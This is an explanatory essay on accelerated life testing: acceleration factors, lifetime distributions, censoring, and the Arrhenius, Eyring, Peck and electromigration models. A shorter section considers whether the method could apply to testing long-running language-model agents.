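# Why accelerated life testing needs a known failure mechanism, and what language-model testing lacks

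## What accelerated life testing is for

In accelerated life testing, reliability engineers run a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in service, so that failures that would take years appear within weeks. They then use the results to estimate how long the product would last under normal conditions. Manufacturers have used the method for decades to certify components, compare suppliers and judge whether a part will last as long as its buyer needs.

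Engineers define quality as the share of units that meet their specification when they ship, and reliability as the share that still meet it a month or ten years later. Reliability is much harder to measure because you have to wait to see which units fail.

### Too few failures to count

*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. If the components are reliable, nearly all of them will still be running when the test ends, so the engineers will know very little about how they will perform years later.

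NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls it a paradox that a very reliable product fails so seldom in tests that its maker struggles to prove how reliable it is. Information about the failure rate comes from failures, and units that survive contribute little. The relative error in an estimated failure rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, or about 45% with five failures and 71% with two. A test in which 5 out of 10 units fail is therefore more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 fail, despite the 990 extra units.

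NIST puts the failure rates of memory chips in parts per million per thousand hours. Suppose the true rate is ten per million per thousand hours. A manufacturer who runs 1,000 chips for six weeks (about a thousand hours) should expect one hundredth of a failure, and would need a million chips to expect ten. If none of the 1,000 chips fail, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 chips in 1,000 fail per thousand hours, a limit 300 times the true rate. The designers also have no broken chip to examine, so they can't learn from the test what to improve.

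### What failed, and what made it fail

When a product fails, engineers distinguish the failure mode, which is what they see, from the failure mechanism, which is the process that caused it. The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* describes the failure mode as the "outward appearance" of the failure.

When an internal connection in a sealed chip does not conduct, the failure mode is an open circuit. The mechanism may be corrosion from moisture that got in through a poor seal. But the handbook *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials* also links open circuits to errors in the mask, the pattern that lays out the chip's wiring during manufacture, in which case the connection was missing from the start. A meter gives the same reading either way. A hot, damp chamber speeds up corrosion but has no effect on a mask error, so a tester who records only "open circuit" cannot tell whether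 the chamber's result means anything for chips in service.

One product can also fail in several modes. A capacitor, in the example from IEEE's *Failure Mode*, may fail open, fail short or drift from its rated value. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary now marked "obsolete", allowed the process that leads to failure to be physical, chemical or logical, which could include processes in software.

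### The terms of a test

A stress is any condition that testers raise above its normal level, such as temperature, humidity, voltage or vibration. Use conditions are the levels of these in normal service. Engineers multiply a product's life under the test stress by an acceleration factor to get its life under use conditions. With a factor of 50, a part that lasts 1,000 hours in a test oven should last 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, in the field. This calculation assumes that stress changes only the speed of failure. Each failure mechanism has its own factor, and NIST thinks two mechanisms are unlikely to share the same one.

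Units off the same production line do not all fail at the same moment, so "life" has to mean a spread of lives. A lifetime distribution gives the proportion of units that have failed by each time t. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The characteristic life, η, sets the time scale: by t = η, about 63% of units have failed, whatever the value of β. The shape parameter, β, determines the form of the distribution apart from that scale. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with η = 8,000 hours and β = 1.5. If a typical pump runs 800 hours a year, it runs 4,000 hours in five years. The exponent is then (4,000/8,000)^1.5 = 0.354 and F is 0.298, so about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. With the same characteristic life, the share would be 39% if β were 1 and 12% if β were 3.

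The shape parameter also has a physical meaning. Below 1, the failure rate among the survivors falls with age, as it does when a batch contains some defective units that fail early. At 1, the rate is constant, so an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next month than a new one. Above 1, the rate rises with age, as it does when parts wear out. Many populations go through all three phases in turn, with a high but falling rate in the first weeks or months, a long flat stretch, and then a rise as parts wear out. Engineers call the graph of this failure rate against age the bathtub curve.

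Tests usually stop before every unit has failed. For the survivors, the engineer knows only that their lives exceed the length of the test, and such data are called right-censored, or simply censored. Leaving the survivors out would badly underestimate the product's life. If a manufacturer ran 100 of those fuel pumps for 1,000 hours, about four would fail, and their average life would be below 1,000 hours, while the median life of the whole population is about 6,300 hours. Standard methods therefore use both the exact failure times and the survivors' running times. Censoring also helps when a product can fail in more than one way. An analyst studying one failure mode can treat a unit that failed in another as censored at the moment it failed, provided the two modes are independent.

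### Ways to gain time

The mildest way to speed up a test is to run the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, the median falls to roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor is 112/8 = 14, and calculating it requires no knowledge of chemistry. The calculation does assume that the bearing survives the same number of loads whether it runs about once a day or 16 times a day, which might not be true if it never cools or dries between loads. The method also works only for products that stand idle some of the time, so it can't speed up a test of a satellite component that already runs around the clock.

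For such a component, engineers can speed up the ageing itself. Heat and humidity speed up chemical processes, such as the weakening of an adhesive bond or the growth of a conducting filament across an insulator until it causes a short circuit. Engineers can also increase the load on the product with higher pressure, higher voltage or wider temperature swings. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it, so a weakening unit fails sooner under a heavier load. Some variables do both. Voltage can speed up an electrochemical reaction and also raise the load relative to the unit's strength. Escobar and Meeker warn that in such cases there may not be enough physical knowledge for an adequate model.

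Engineers can sometimes test reliability without waiting for failures. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defence systems, describes tests that measure degradation before failure, such as an electrical resistance drifting towards an unacceptable value or a rubber part changing in hardness. These tests often yield more information from the same number of units than tests that wait for failures, and that information is more closely tied to the failure mechanism. However, they cannot be used on some systems, which fail suddenly without any measurable decline.

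Some accelerated tests predict how long a product will last, and others find its weaknesses, even when both use the same oven and shaking table. Escobar and Meeker call the first kind quantitative and the second qualitative. Highly accelerated life testing (HALT), in which engineers raise the stress until something breaks, is qualitative even though its name includes "life testing".

### Why the question arises for language models

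People who test AI systems also have too little time and see too few failures. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how probable each possible next token is. Its context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, such as instructions, earlier conversation, documents and the results of its own actions. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, and is unrelated to heat. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and often with a memory, so that it can use the result of one action to choose the next.

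Tests of these systems are mostly short. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compare them to exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours, but they are interested in deployments that last weeks to months. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment. Deployed agents, however, work with databases that migrate and interfaces that change format.

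Agents already run for days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a complete computer-checked proof, which its model Claude had written largely autonomously over 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that the effort took dozens of agents and roughly 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A ten-minute test has little chance of showing that failure, because so short a project has little state to track. The team fixed the problem by moving the agents to a platform that kept a shared record of what remained to prove, so at least part of the system's reliability came from outside the model.

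Testers can run longer tests, and some do, but the cost rises quickly. In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens, or about 2 billion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the output of that one run would cost a customer about $80,000. A hundred repeats, which is not many for estimating the rate of an uncommon failure, would cost about $8 million, not counting input tokens.

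Longer tests are starting to appear. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns of agents for 15 days, with identical roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single company's model, and the fifth mixed them. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population, with differences visible within the first week. Each town was run only once, so it is hard to separate the effect of the models from chance, but a score taken after an hour would have missed most of the difference. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work in a command line, cites scores of 65–73% on a standard set of coding tasks and 21–25% on a set that requires extended changes across many files. The second set may well be harder as well as longer, so duration may not explain the whole drop.

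High request volume causes a separate problem. A model behind a popular service may answer millions of requests, and a fault that appears once in 100,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts. After release, the same fault would appear about ten times in every million requests. Testers face the same problem as the memory-chip maker, so it is natural to consider the same remedy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends accelerated testing for AI agents because random testing may rarely meet the conditions that account for most of the risk.

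Eleven years earlier, the National Research Council had listed accelerated life testing among the techniques that apply only to hardware. That view is plausible because a bearing loses metal over ten million turns, whereas a model's weights are the same after ten million requests unless somebody retrains it. But an agent's context, its memory and the files it works on do change over a long run, and a team of agents can lose track of its project without any change to the weights.

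## The assumption that stress changes only the speed of failure

Whether accelerated testing could carry over from bearings to language models depends on what the calculation requires of the thing under test. For hardware, the requirement fits on one line. If T(use) is the life a unit would have in normal service and T(stress) is its life in the test, then for every unit

T(stress) = T(use)/AF

where AF, the acceleration factor, is the same for weak and strong units at a given level of stress. NIST calls this true acceleration. Escobar and Meeker describe it as a very special case of the ways in which stress can alter lifetimes. Stress could also speed up early failures more than late ones, or shorten some lives and lengthen others.

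Nobody can check the equation one unit at a time, because a unit that has failed in an oven cannot fail again in the field. Engineers compare groups of units instead, using relations that follow from the equation:

F_use(t) = F_stress(t/AF)

h_use(t) = (1/AF) × h_stress(t/AF)

F is the share of units that have failed by time t, and h is the failure rate among the survivors. The share that fails within t hours of service equals the share that fails within t/AF hours of testing. The failure rate at t hours of service equals the failure rate at t/AF hours of testing, divided by AF because each test hour does the damage of AF hours of service.

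In NIST's fuel pump example, 30% of pumps fail within 4,000 hours of use. If a test speeds up their wear 50 times, 30% fail within 80 test hours. The failure rate at that point in the test is about 0.66% per hour, 50 times the rate of 0.013% per hour at 4,000 hours in service. An engineer who compared the two groups after 80 hours each would find a ratio of about 350, because pumps in service have hardly begun to wear by then. Comparing at the same clock time gives the correct ratio only when the failure rate is constant.

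### Why one mechanism can give one factor

For some mechanisms the equation follows from the chemistry. Escobar and Meeker derive it for damage caused by a simple reaction. An adhesive bond that weakens as its material reacts could be an example. The reaction slows as the unreacted material runs out, so the damage D rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a limit, D∞:

D(t) = D∞ × (1 − exp(−R × AF × t))

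R is the speed of the reaction under use conditions, and AF is the number by which the test multiplies that speed. The unit fails when the damage reaches a fixed threshold, D_f, which for the bond would be the point where it can no longer hold its load. Setting D(t) equal to D_f and solving for the time gives

T = −ln(1 − D_f/D∞) / (R × AF)

In normal service AF is 1, so the life is −ln(1 − D_f/D∞)/R. The test life is the service life divided by AF. If the bond fails when half the reaction is complete, −ln(1 − D_f/D∞) equals 0.693. With R at 0.00001 per hour, the bond lasts 69,300 hours in service, or nearly eight years. In a test that speeds up the reaction 50 times, the bond fails in 1,386 hours, or about eight weeks.

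Units can still differ from one another. One bond may have a lower threshold because the factory applied too little adhesive, and another may react faster because of an impurity. These differences change T(use), but the test divides every T(use) by the same AF. The result also holds for any shape of curve, because AF and t appear only as a product. An hour of testing therefore takes the unit exactly as far along its curve as AF hours of service.

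The derivation holds only if stress changes nothing but the speed. Suppose heat also raised the limit D∞ by 20%. The factor would then be 64 instead of 50 for a bond that fails at half the original limit, and 83 for one that fails at nine tenths of it, so no single factor would convert both bonds' test lives to lives in normal use.

Most real degradation involves several steps, each with a different response to temperature. Escobar and Meeker argue that a simple model can still work if one step is so slow that it controls the pace of the whole process. For example, a failure might need a slow step of 1,000 hours followed by a quick one of 10 hours. If a test speeds up the slow step 50 times and the quick one only 5 times, the total falls from 1,010 hours to 22, a factor of 46, which is close to the slow step's factor of 50. If the two steps took 505 hours each, the total would fall to 111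 hours, a factor of only 9. That factor would also vary between units if the time were split differently between their steps.

Even in the favourable case, the quick step takes up 1% of the unit's life in service but 9% in the test. At a high enough temperature it would become the slower of the two, and the test would then mostly measure a step that hardly matters in the field. Escobar and Meeker call the reliance on one controlling step a strong assumption that engineers usually cannot verify completely. *Accelerated Life Tests* (Meeker and Escobar, 1999) describes a test of an integrated circuit that relied on the belief that a single reaction of the kind in the equation above would adequately describe the dominant failure mechanism.

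### Parallel lines on a probability plot

Engineers can test a consequence of this assumption. If stress divides every unit's life by the same acceleration factor (AF), the distribution of lives shrinks along the time axis but keeps its shape. For a Weibull population, the characteristic life η becomes η/AF and the shape parameter β stays the same.

Engineers look for this with a probability plot, a graph with its axes stretched so that a given type of distribution appears as a straight line. Rearranging the Weibull formula shows how the stretching works:

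ln(−ln(1 − F)) = β ln t − β ln η

If you plot the left-hand side against ln t, the slope of the line is β. Dividing every life by AF shifts the line sideways by ln AF without changing its slope. Groups tested at three temperatures should therefore give three roughly parallel lines, and the horizontal gap between any two is the logarithm of the acceleration factor between those temperatures. The same holds for the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. Its shape parameter is σ, the standard deviation of those logarithms.

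If the slopes clearly differ, no single factor can convert test life to service life, because the ratio between the two is not the same for early failures as for late ones. Meeker (2016) says in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* that a shift in slope often indicates a different failure mode.

Slopes can also differ without a new failure mechanism. In metal fatigue, the spread of lives typically widens as stress falls. Escobar and Meeker discuss fatigue tests on a superalloy in which the statistical evidence for this widening was weak. They still thought it reasonable to let the spread vary with stress, because assuming a constant spread could make the metal look more durable at low stress than it is. The error can be large for the weakest units. If σ were 0.3 in a lognormal test population but 0.6 in service, the first 1% of units would fail by half the median life in the test and by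 a quarter of it in service. An engineer who used the test's σ for service would predict those first failures twice as late as they would occur.

Parallel lines don't prove that the failure mechanism is the same, because the plot shows only failure times, and two unrelated mechanisms can easily have the same shape parameter. Suppose moisture slowly corrodes a chip in service with β = 2, and a hot chamber cracks the chip's package instead, also with β = 2. The lines would be parallel, but the acceleration factor calculated from the gap between them would have no physical meaning. Testers have to open the failed units to find out whether the mechanism is the same.

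Chance variation in small groups is a further problem, because it can make identical populations look different or hide a real difference. Meeker warns against reading too much into such variation by showing plots of simulated samples of 10, 20 and 40 units, all drawn from a single distribution.

A formal statistical test removes some of the guesswork but cannot make up for missing failures. In *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing*, Liley (2015) analysed 40 samples of motor insulation, ten at each of four temperatures from 150 °C to 220 °C, and compared two models. One gave all four groups the same σ and used the Arrhenius formula to relate typical life to temperature. The other fitted each group separately. The separate fits did slightly better, but the test statistic was 2.38, below the roughly 9.3 needed to reject the shared model.

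However, all ten samples at 150 °C were still working when their test ended at 8,064 hours. A group with no failures has no slope, so the comparison of slopes used only the groups at 170 °C and above. Liley's estimate of the median life at the insulation's design temperature of 130 °C, about 34,000 hours, therefore relies on a pattern observed only at temperatures at least 40 degrees higher.

### Device-A and the missing failures at 10 °C

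Escobar and Meeker give a fuller example, a test of an unidentified electronic device they call Device-A. Its engineers wanted to know whether it would meet a failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. They tested 165 devices at four temperatures and stopped the test at 5,000 hours.

ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model* lists every failure time and the parameter values fitted to them in Meeker and Escobar's textbook. The fitted model uses the same σ, 0.98, for all four temperatures. Its activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the mechanism, is 0.63 electronvolts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those values.

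| Temperature | Devices | Failed by 5,000 hours | First failure | Failures expected from the model | Acceleration factor relative to 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 | none | 0.002 | 1 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 | 1,298 hours | 9.5 | 12 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 | 581 hours | 10.9 | 48 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 | 283 hours | 13.7 | 164 |

The model fits the three hotter groups well. For 10 °C, it predicts a median life of about 24 years, with 0.09% of devices failing by 10,000 hours and 2.3% by 30,000 hours.

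The result at 10 °C is also consistent with the model, but a sample of 30 devices was too small to reliably reveal even a large error. If 2% of devices failed within 5,000 hours at that temperature, about 300 times the predicted share, the sample would still be slightly more likely than not to show no failures. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only a share above about 9.5%, which is more than a thousand times the prediction. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually contain no useful information about errors in the model at stresses close to use conditions.

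The hotter groups also provide less evidence about the target period than one would expect from their 33 failures. According to the model, 30,000 hours at 10 °C correspond to about 2,550 hours at 40 °C, 630 hours at 60 °C and 183 hours at 80 °C. Only three failures came that early, two at 40 °C and one at 60 °C. All 14 failures at 80 °C correspond to more than 30,000 hours in service. For the 10,000-hour target, the equivalent times are about 850, 210 and 61 hours, and no device had failed by then.

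The 10,000-hour estimate therefore depends on the assumed form of the distribution in a region with no observed failures. NIST warns that a Weibull and a lognormal distribution can fit the same small data set equally well but predict failure rates in service that differ by orders of magnitude. For Device-A, a Weibull curve that matches the fitted lognormal at the 10% and 50% failure points would predict that 0.7% of devices fail by 10,000 hours, nearly eight times the lognormal figure. Both curves use the same acceleration factors, so the estimate could be badly wrong even if those factors were exactly right.

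The acceleration factors are also uncertain. ReliaWiki gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.79 electronvolts for the activation energy. Between 10 °C and 80 °C, that range corresponds to acceleration factors from about 45 to 610. The interval is calculated assuming that a single mechanism is at work and that the Arrhenius formula describes it, so it doesn't account for the possibility that either assumption is wrong.

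### Running a product more often

The most direct way to avoid such uncertainty is to keep the temperature unchanged and use the product more often. This shortened the washing-machine bearing's median life from 12 years to about 10 months. The factor of 14 was the ratio of the use rates, so there was no activation energy to estimate.

That calculation assumes that the number of cycles a product survives does not depend on how quickly the cycles follow one another, a condition Escobar and Meeker call reciprocity. They cite an experiment in which engineers raised the frequency of an alternating voltage on electrical insulation from 60 to 412 cycles per second. The insulation's life fell by a factor of roughly 6.9, the same as the ratio of the frequencies.

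Reciprocity is plausible when each cycle resembles normal use and the product returns to its resting state before the next cycle begins. A toaster in a kitchen cools down between breakfasts, but if a tester runs it without pauses, each cycle starts hotter than the one before. The tester has then unintentionally raised the temperature, and the number of cycles the toaster lasts may depend on the pace of the test. The washing machine is also at some risk of this, since 16 loads a day leave 90 minutes per load, including the wash itself.

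The same concern limits tests of metal fatigue. At 50 cycles per second, a machine can bend a specimen a million times in about five hours, but a hundred million cycles take about 20 days, so engineers have a strong incentive to run the test faster. Faster bending can heat the metal and change the number of cycles it survives. Engineers testing rolling bearings have worried instead that changing the speed would alter how the lubricant spreads over the surface.

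Fast cycling can also make a product look too durable. Escobar and Meeker report that some copier parts survive more copies when the machine prints at a higher rate. They also note that a product may deteriorate while idle. A bearing that rusts between washes would have 12 years to rust in a home but only 10 months in the test, for the same number of turns.

When reciprocity fails, engineers often raise the ratio of use rates to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. If p were 0.9 rather than 1 for the washing-machine bearing, the true factor would be 10.8 instead of 14, and a bearing with a predicted life of 12 years would last only about 9. *Accelerated Life Tests at Higher Usage Rates* (2005) proposes a model of this kind of dependence for tests that raise the stress and the usage rate together.

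Engineers who use this method still take the products apart. *Reliability Assessment By Use-Rate Acceleration* (Doganaksoy, Hahn and Meeker, 2007) describes a test of a new washing-machine motor in which four motors failed. The engineers dismantled all four and a sample of the motors still running, and traced the failures to a manufacturing defect.

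## The Arrhenius, Eyring, Peck and Coffin-Manson models

When engineers speed up a test by running a product more often, they can read the acceleration factor off the test plan. They can't do this with heat, damp or temperature swings, because an adhesive in a 120 °C oven does not age 2.4 times as fast as it does in a 50 °C machine. For these stresses, engineers need what NIST calls an acceleration model, a formula that relates the level of stress to the speed of the failure mechanism. The acceleration factor is a ratio of two lifetimes, so any constant that multiplies both cancels out. Engineers can therefore calculate the factor without knowing how long the product lasts, as long as they know how steeply its life changes with stress.

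### Heat and the energy barrier

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found the oldest of these formulas in the late 1800s, by observing how the speed of chemical reactions rises with temperature:

R = γ₀ × exp(−Ea/(k × T))

R is the speed of the reaction and T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy and equals 1/11,605 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy in eV, and γ₀ is a material constant that cancels out of the acceleration factor.

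The usual explanation is that molecules have to cross an energy barrier before they can react, and the activation energy, Ea, is the height of that barrier. At any moment, almost all of them have too little energy, and the share with enough is roughly exp(−Ea/kT). For a barrier of 0.5 eV, that is about 3.5 molecules in a billion at 25 °C and about 470 in a billion at 125 °C. The reaction runs 133 times as fast, although the absolute temperature has risen by only a third, from 298 to 398 kelvin. Doubling the activation energy squares the factor, and for a barrier of 1.0 eV, NIST gives 17,597 between the same two temperatures.

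Dividing the speed in the test by the speed in use gives

AF = exp[Ea × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Escobar and Meeker apply this to a power element with an adhesive bond, which its makers designed for use at 50 °C and planned to test at 120 °C. The difference between 1/323.15 and 1/393.15 is 0.000551, and multiplying by 11,605 gives 6.39. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The factor is 12.9 at 0.4 eV, 24.5 at 0.5 eV and 46.4 at 0.6 eV. A bond that lasts 1,000 hours in the oven would therefore last about a year and a half in service at 0.4 eV and more than five years at 0.6 eV.

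Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at two or more temperatures, but small samples make the estimate imprecise. If they test the power element at 100 °C and 120 °C, the cooler group should last 1.9 times as long as the hotter one for an activation energy of 0.4 eV, 2.2 times as long for 0.5 eV and 2.6 times as long for 0.6 eV. With ten failures in each group and a typical spread of lives (a lognormal σ of 0.5), the measured ratio has a standard error of about 22%. That is larger than the gap between 1.9 and 2.2, so the test could easily fail to narrow the range of factors the engineers started with.

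A wider gap between the test temperatures would help. Blish and Durrant (2000), in *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, a review for the chip industry's research consortium, advise a gap wide enough to change the speed of failure at least several-fold, and preferably by orders of magnitude. Near 100 °C, a rise of 20 degrees roughly triples the speed of a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. They also warn against introducing a different failure mechanism. The two recommendations conflict, since every extra degree makes a new mechanism more likely.

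The temperature in the formula is measured where the failure develops, and it may be well above the air temperature. If the adhesive in a working power element ran 15 degrees hotter than its 50 °C surroundings, and the engineers tested it in the oven with the power off, the acceleration factor at 0.5 eV would be 11 instead of 24.5.

According to NIST, the Arrhenius formula has worked well for mechanisms that depend on chemical reactions, diffusion or the migration of atoms, which cause many of the electronic failures that don't involve mechanical fatigue. Its record for motor insulation is so good that if data disagreed with the formula, the statistician Wayne Nelson, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, would suspect the data first.

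However, the Arrhenius formula strictly describes a simple one-step reaction, so Escobar and Meeker prefer to call the constant fitted to most real failures a "quasi-activation energy". The formula holds only over a limited range of temperatures, and it breaks down where reactions with different activation energies compete or where the material softens, melts or otherwise changes. A single Arrhenius mechanism gives a straight line when the logarithm of the failure speed is plotted against 1/T, so engineers look for a bend within the range they tested.

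### What Eyring's theory adds

Arrhenius's formula was a summary of observations. In the twentieth century, the chemist Henry Eyring developed a theory of reaction speeds from chemistry and quantum mechanics. In the form that reliability engineers use, it adds one term:

R = γ₀ × T^m × exp(−Ea/(k × T))

The exponent m depends on the details of the reaction and is usually fixed between 0 and 1 in published applications. When m is 0, the formula is the same as Arrhenius's. The exponential term dominates even when m is 1, which explains why Arrhenius's formula had worked so well without the theory.

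Escobar and Meeker give the example of a failure mechanism in the metal wiring of an electronic device, with an activation energy of about 1.2 eV. The device operates at 90 °C and is tested at 160 °C. Arrhenius's formula gives an acceleration factor of 491. With m = 1, Eyring's formula multiplies this by the ratio of the absolute temperatures (433.15/363.15, or 1.19), which gives 586.

The 19% difference, though large enough to matter to a buyer, is misleading because it assumes the same activation energy in both formulas. Engineers who estimate the activation energy from data will get a different value for each. If devices tested at 140 °C last 4.74 times as long as devices tested at 160 °C, Arrhenius's formula attributes the whole ratio to the energy barrier and gives an activation energy of 1.20 eV. In Eyring's formula, the T^m term accounts for about 5% of the ratio, so the activation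 energy is 1.16 eV. Extrapolating to 90 °C then gives factors of 491 with Arrhenius's formula and about 485 with Eyring's. The difference is now only about 1%, and Eyring's factor is the lower one.

In any normal set of test results, m and the activation energy compensate for each other in this way, and Escobar and Meeker conclude that only an extremely large amount of data could separate them. If physical theory fixes m, Eyring's formula might give a better extrapolation to low temperatures. Otherwise engineers usually drop the extra term. Eyring's formula also shares the main weakness of Arrhenius's, which is that it describes only one reaction at a time.

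### Adding voltage or current

For testers, the more useful part of Eyring's work is that the model extends to other stresses. With one additional stress, it becomes

R = γ₀ × T^m × exp(−Ea/(k × T)) × exp(γ₂X + γ₃X/(k × T))

X is some function of the added stress, γ₂ gives the strength of its effect, and γ₃ allows that effect to change with temperature. NIST counts five constants for temperature and one other stress, and two more for each further stress. The general model also doesn't specify the form of X, which could be the voltage, its logarithm or something else, depending on the mechanism.

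In practice, engineers simplify the model by setting m and γ₃ to zero. The effects of the stresses are then independent, and the total acceleration factor is the product of a factor for each. If X is the logarithm of a stress S, the factor for that stress is a power of the ratio:

AF = (S_test/S_use)^γ₂

Escobar and Meeker use such a power rule for the insulation of a generator meant to operate at 120 volts per millimetre. They estimate the exponent at 9, so a test at 170 volts per millimetre speeds up failure about 23 times, or (170/120)^9. That factor would be about 11 if the exponent were 7 and about 46 if it were 11. The engineers tested 15 electrodes at each of five voltages, and all 15 at the lowest voltage, 170, were still working when the test ended after 6,480 hours. The estimate of the exponent therefore depends mostly on failures at 190 volts per millimetre and above, and predicting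 life at 120 requires the power rule to hold down to that level. Escobar and Meeker regard the rule as empirical because nobody has derived it from what happens to the insulation's molecules.

Black's equation for electromigration is another simplified Eyring model. In electromigration, a strong current pushes metal atoms along a chip's wiring until a gap opens:

t = A × J^−N × exp(Ea/(k × T))

Here t is the life, A is a constant for the material, and J is the current density, the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area. N is often about 2. Blish and Durrant compare a chip at 50 °C in an office computer with one at 80 °C in a laptop that carries 25% more current. With N = 2 and an activation energy of 0.8 eV, the higher current shortens the chip's life by a factor of 1.56 and the higher temperature by a factor of 11.5. The combined factor is 18, but Blish and Durrant report 15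 because they round the intermediate values.

The equation becomes unreliable at very high currents because the current heats the wire. An engineer who overlooks this heating will attribute its effect to the current itself and get an exponent well above 2. Extrapolating back to a normal current will then greatly overestimate the wire's life. Below a threshold current density, the wire does not fail by electromigration at all. Blish and Durrant subtract this threshold from J when it is large enough to matter.

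Restoring the term for the interaction between stresses can improve these models' fit to test data but make their predictions for normal use worse. Escobar and Meeker recall an analysis of a test with raised temperature and current in which the term improved the fit, but the model predicted shorter lives in normal use than in the test. This happened because the fitted surface curved back on itself outside the range of the data. The error was obvious, but a smaller one of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

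### Peck's formula for heat and damp

Chip makers once sealed chips in airtight packages, then largely moved to moulded epoxy because it was cheaper. Water vapour passes slowly through epoxy. When it reaches the chip, it lets a small current flow between neighbouring aluminium lines, and they corrode. For years the standard check was to run powered chips for 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity, usually allowing no more than 10% to fail. According to *Characterizing the Natural Temperature and Humidity Environment Severity* (2017), such conditions never occur in nature. At first, manufacturers did not try to convert the result into years of service.

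In 1986 the American engineer D. Stewart Peck, in *Comprehensive Model for Humidity Testing Correlation*, gathered the published results on this type of corrosion. Earlier researchers had each fitted a formula to a few tests from one laboratory. Peck had 61 comparisons from many laboratories. He divided the median life under each set of conditions by the median life of the same product at 85 °C and 85%, so that differences in voltage and design would largely cancel. The formula that he fitted was

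t = A × RH^n × exp(Ea/(k × T))

RH is the relative humidity in percent, n is −2.66 and Ea is 0.79 eV. A is a constant that again cancels in the acceleration factor:

AF = (RH_test/RH_use)^2.66 × exp[0.79 × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

For a mild climate of 25 °C and 50% humidity, the humidity part is (85/50)^2.66, or 4.1, and the temperature part is 173. Their product is about 708, so 1,000 hours in the chamber correspond to 708,000 hours, or 81 years, in that climate. In a harsher climate of 40 °C and 95% humidity, the factor is about 29, and 1,000 hours in the chamber correspond to a little over three years.

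Peck found that other pairs of constants fitted almost equally well, such as −2.50 with 0.81 eV and −3.00 with 0.77 eV. The choice hardly matters in the mild climate, where the three pairs give factors between 708 and 745. But at 30 °C and 20% humidity, the factors range from about 4,400 to 7,100. None of Peck's data for epoxy packages came from below 50% humidity, so we can't tell from them which pair is right for dry air.

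Peck thought that chips would outlast the formula's prediction below about 30% humidity, but that this made no practical difference. For a chip with a median life of 5,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, the formula already predicted a median life of 25 million hours at 30 °C and 20% humidity.

The upper limits matter more to testers because they want to finish sooner. By Peck's formula, 20 hours at 140 °C and 100% humidity can replace the standard 1,000 hours. But epoxy has a glass transition temperature, above which it softens and lets water through faster. Peck had results for a product with a stated transition at 145 °C. Its life at 130 °C was at the low end of the normal scatter, but at 150 °C it was almost ten times shorter than the formula predicted. An engineer who converted that result to normal use would have badly underestimated the product's life. Older results at 150 °C and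 above scattered widely in both directions, and Peck recommended new experiments before anyone relied on that range.

Five years later, Hallberg and Peck repeated the exercise in *Recent Humidity Accelerations, a Base for Testing Standards* (1991), using results published from 1979 onwards, and obtained n = −3.0 and Ea = 0.9 eV. These constants raise the factor for the mild climate from 708 to about 1,740, and the 81 years to almost 200. Manufacturers had improved the epoxy in the meantime, particularly by reducing its chlorine content. Products with short lives tended to have lower activation energies. Hallberg and Peck suspected that in some of them water had entered along the metal leads instead of diffusing through the plastic. If so, even "corrosion" is too broad a name for the mechanism, because the constants depend on how the water gets in.

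The form of the equation is also uncertain. Blish and Durrant describe four humidity formulas in common use and call the choice between them "largely personal preference", because few laboratories have tested over a wide enough range to tell them apart. In one, life falls exponentially with humidity, as exp(−a × RH). A comparison they cite favoured this formula, with a between 0.12 and 0.15. In another, life is proportional to exp(b/RH), with b around 300. The table applies the published constants to the same conversion, from 85 °C and 85% humidity to 25 °C and 50%, assuming the same voltage.

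| Effect of humidity on life | Activation energy | Acceleration factor | 1,000 test hours correspond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH^−2.66 (Peck) | 0.79 eV | 708 | 81 years |
| RH^−3.0 (Hallberg and Peck) | 0.9 eV | 1,740 | 198 years |
| exp(−a × RH) (Blish and Durrant) | 0.75 eV, the middle of their range | 8,900 to 25,000 | 1,000 to 2,900 years |
| exp(300/RH) (Blish and Durrant) | 0.3 eV | 84 | 10 years |

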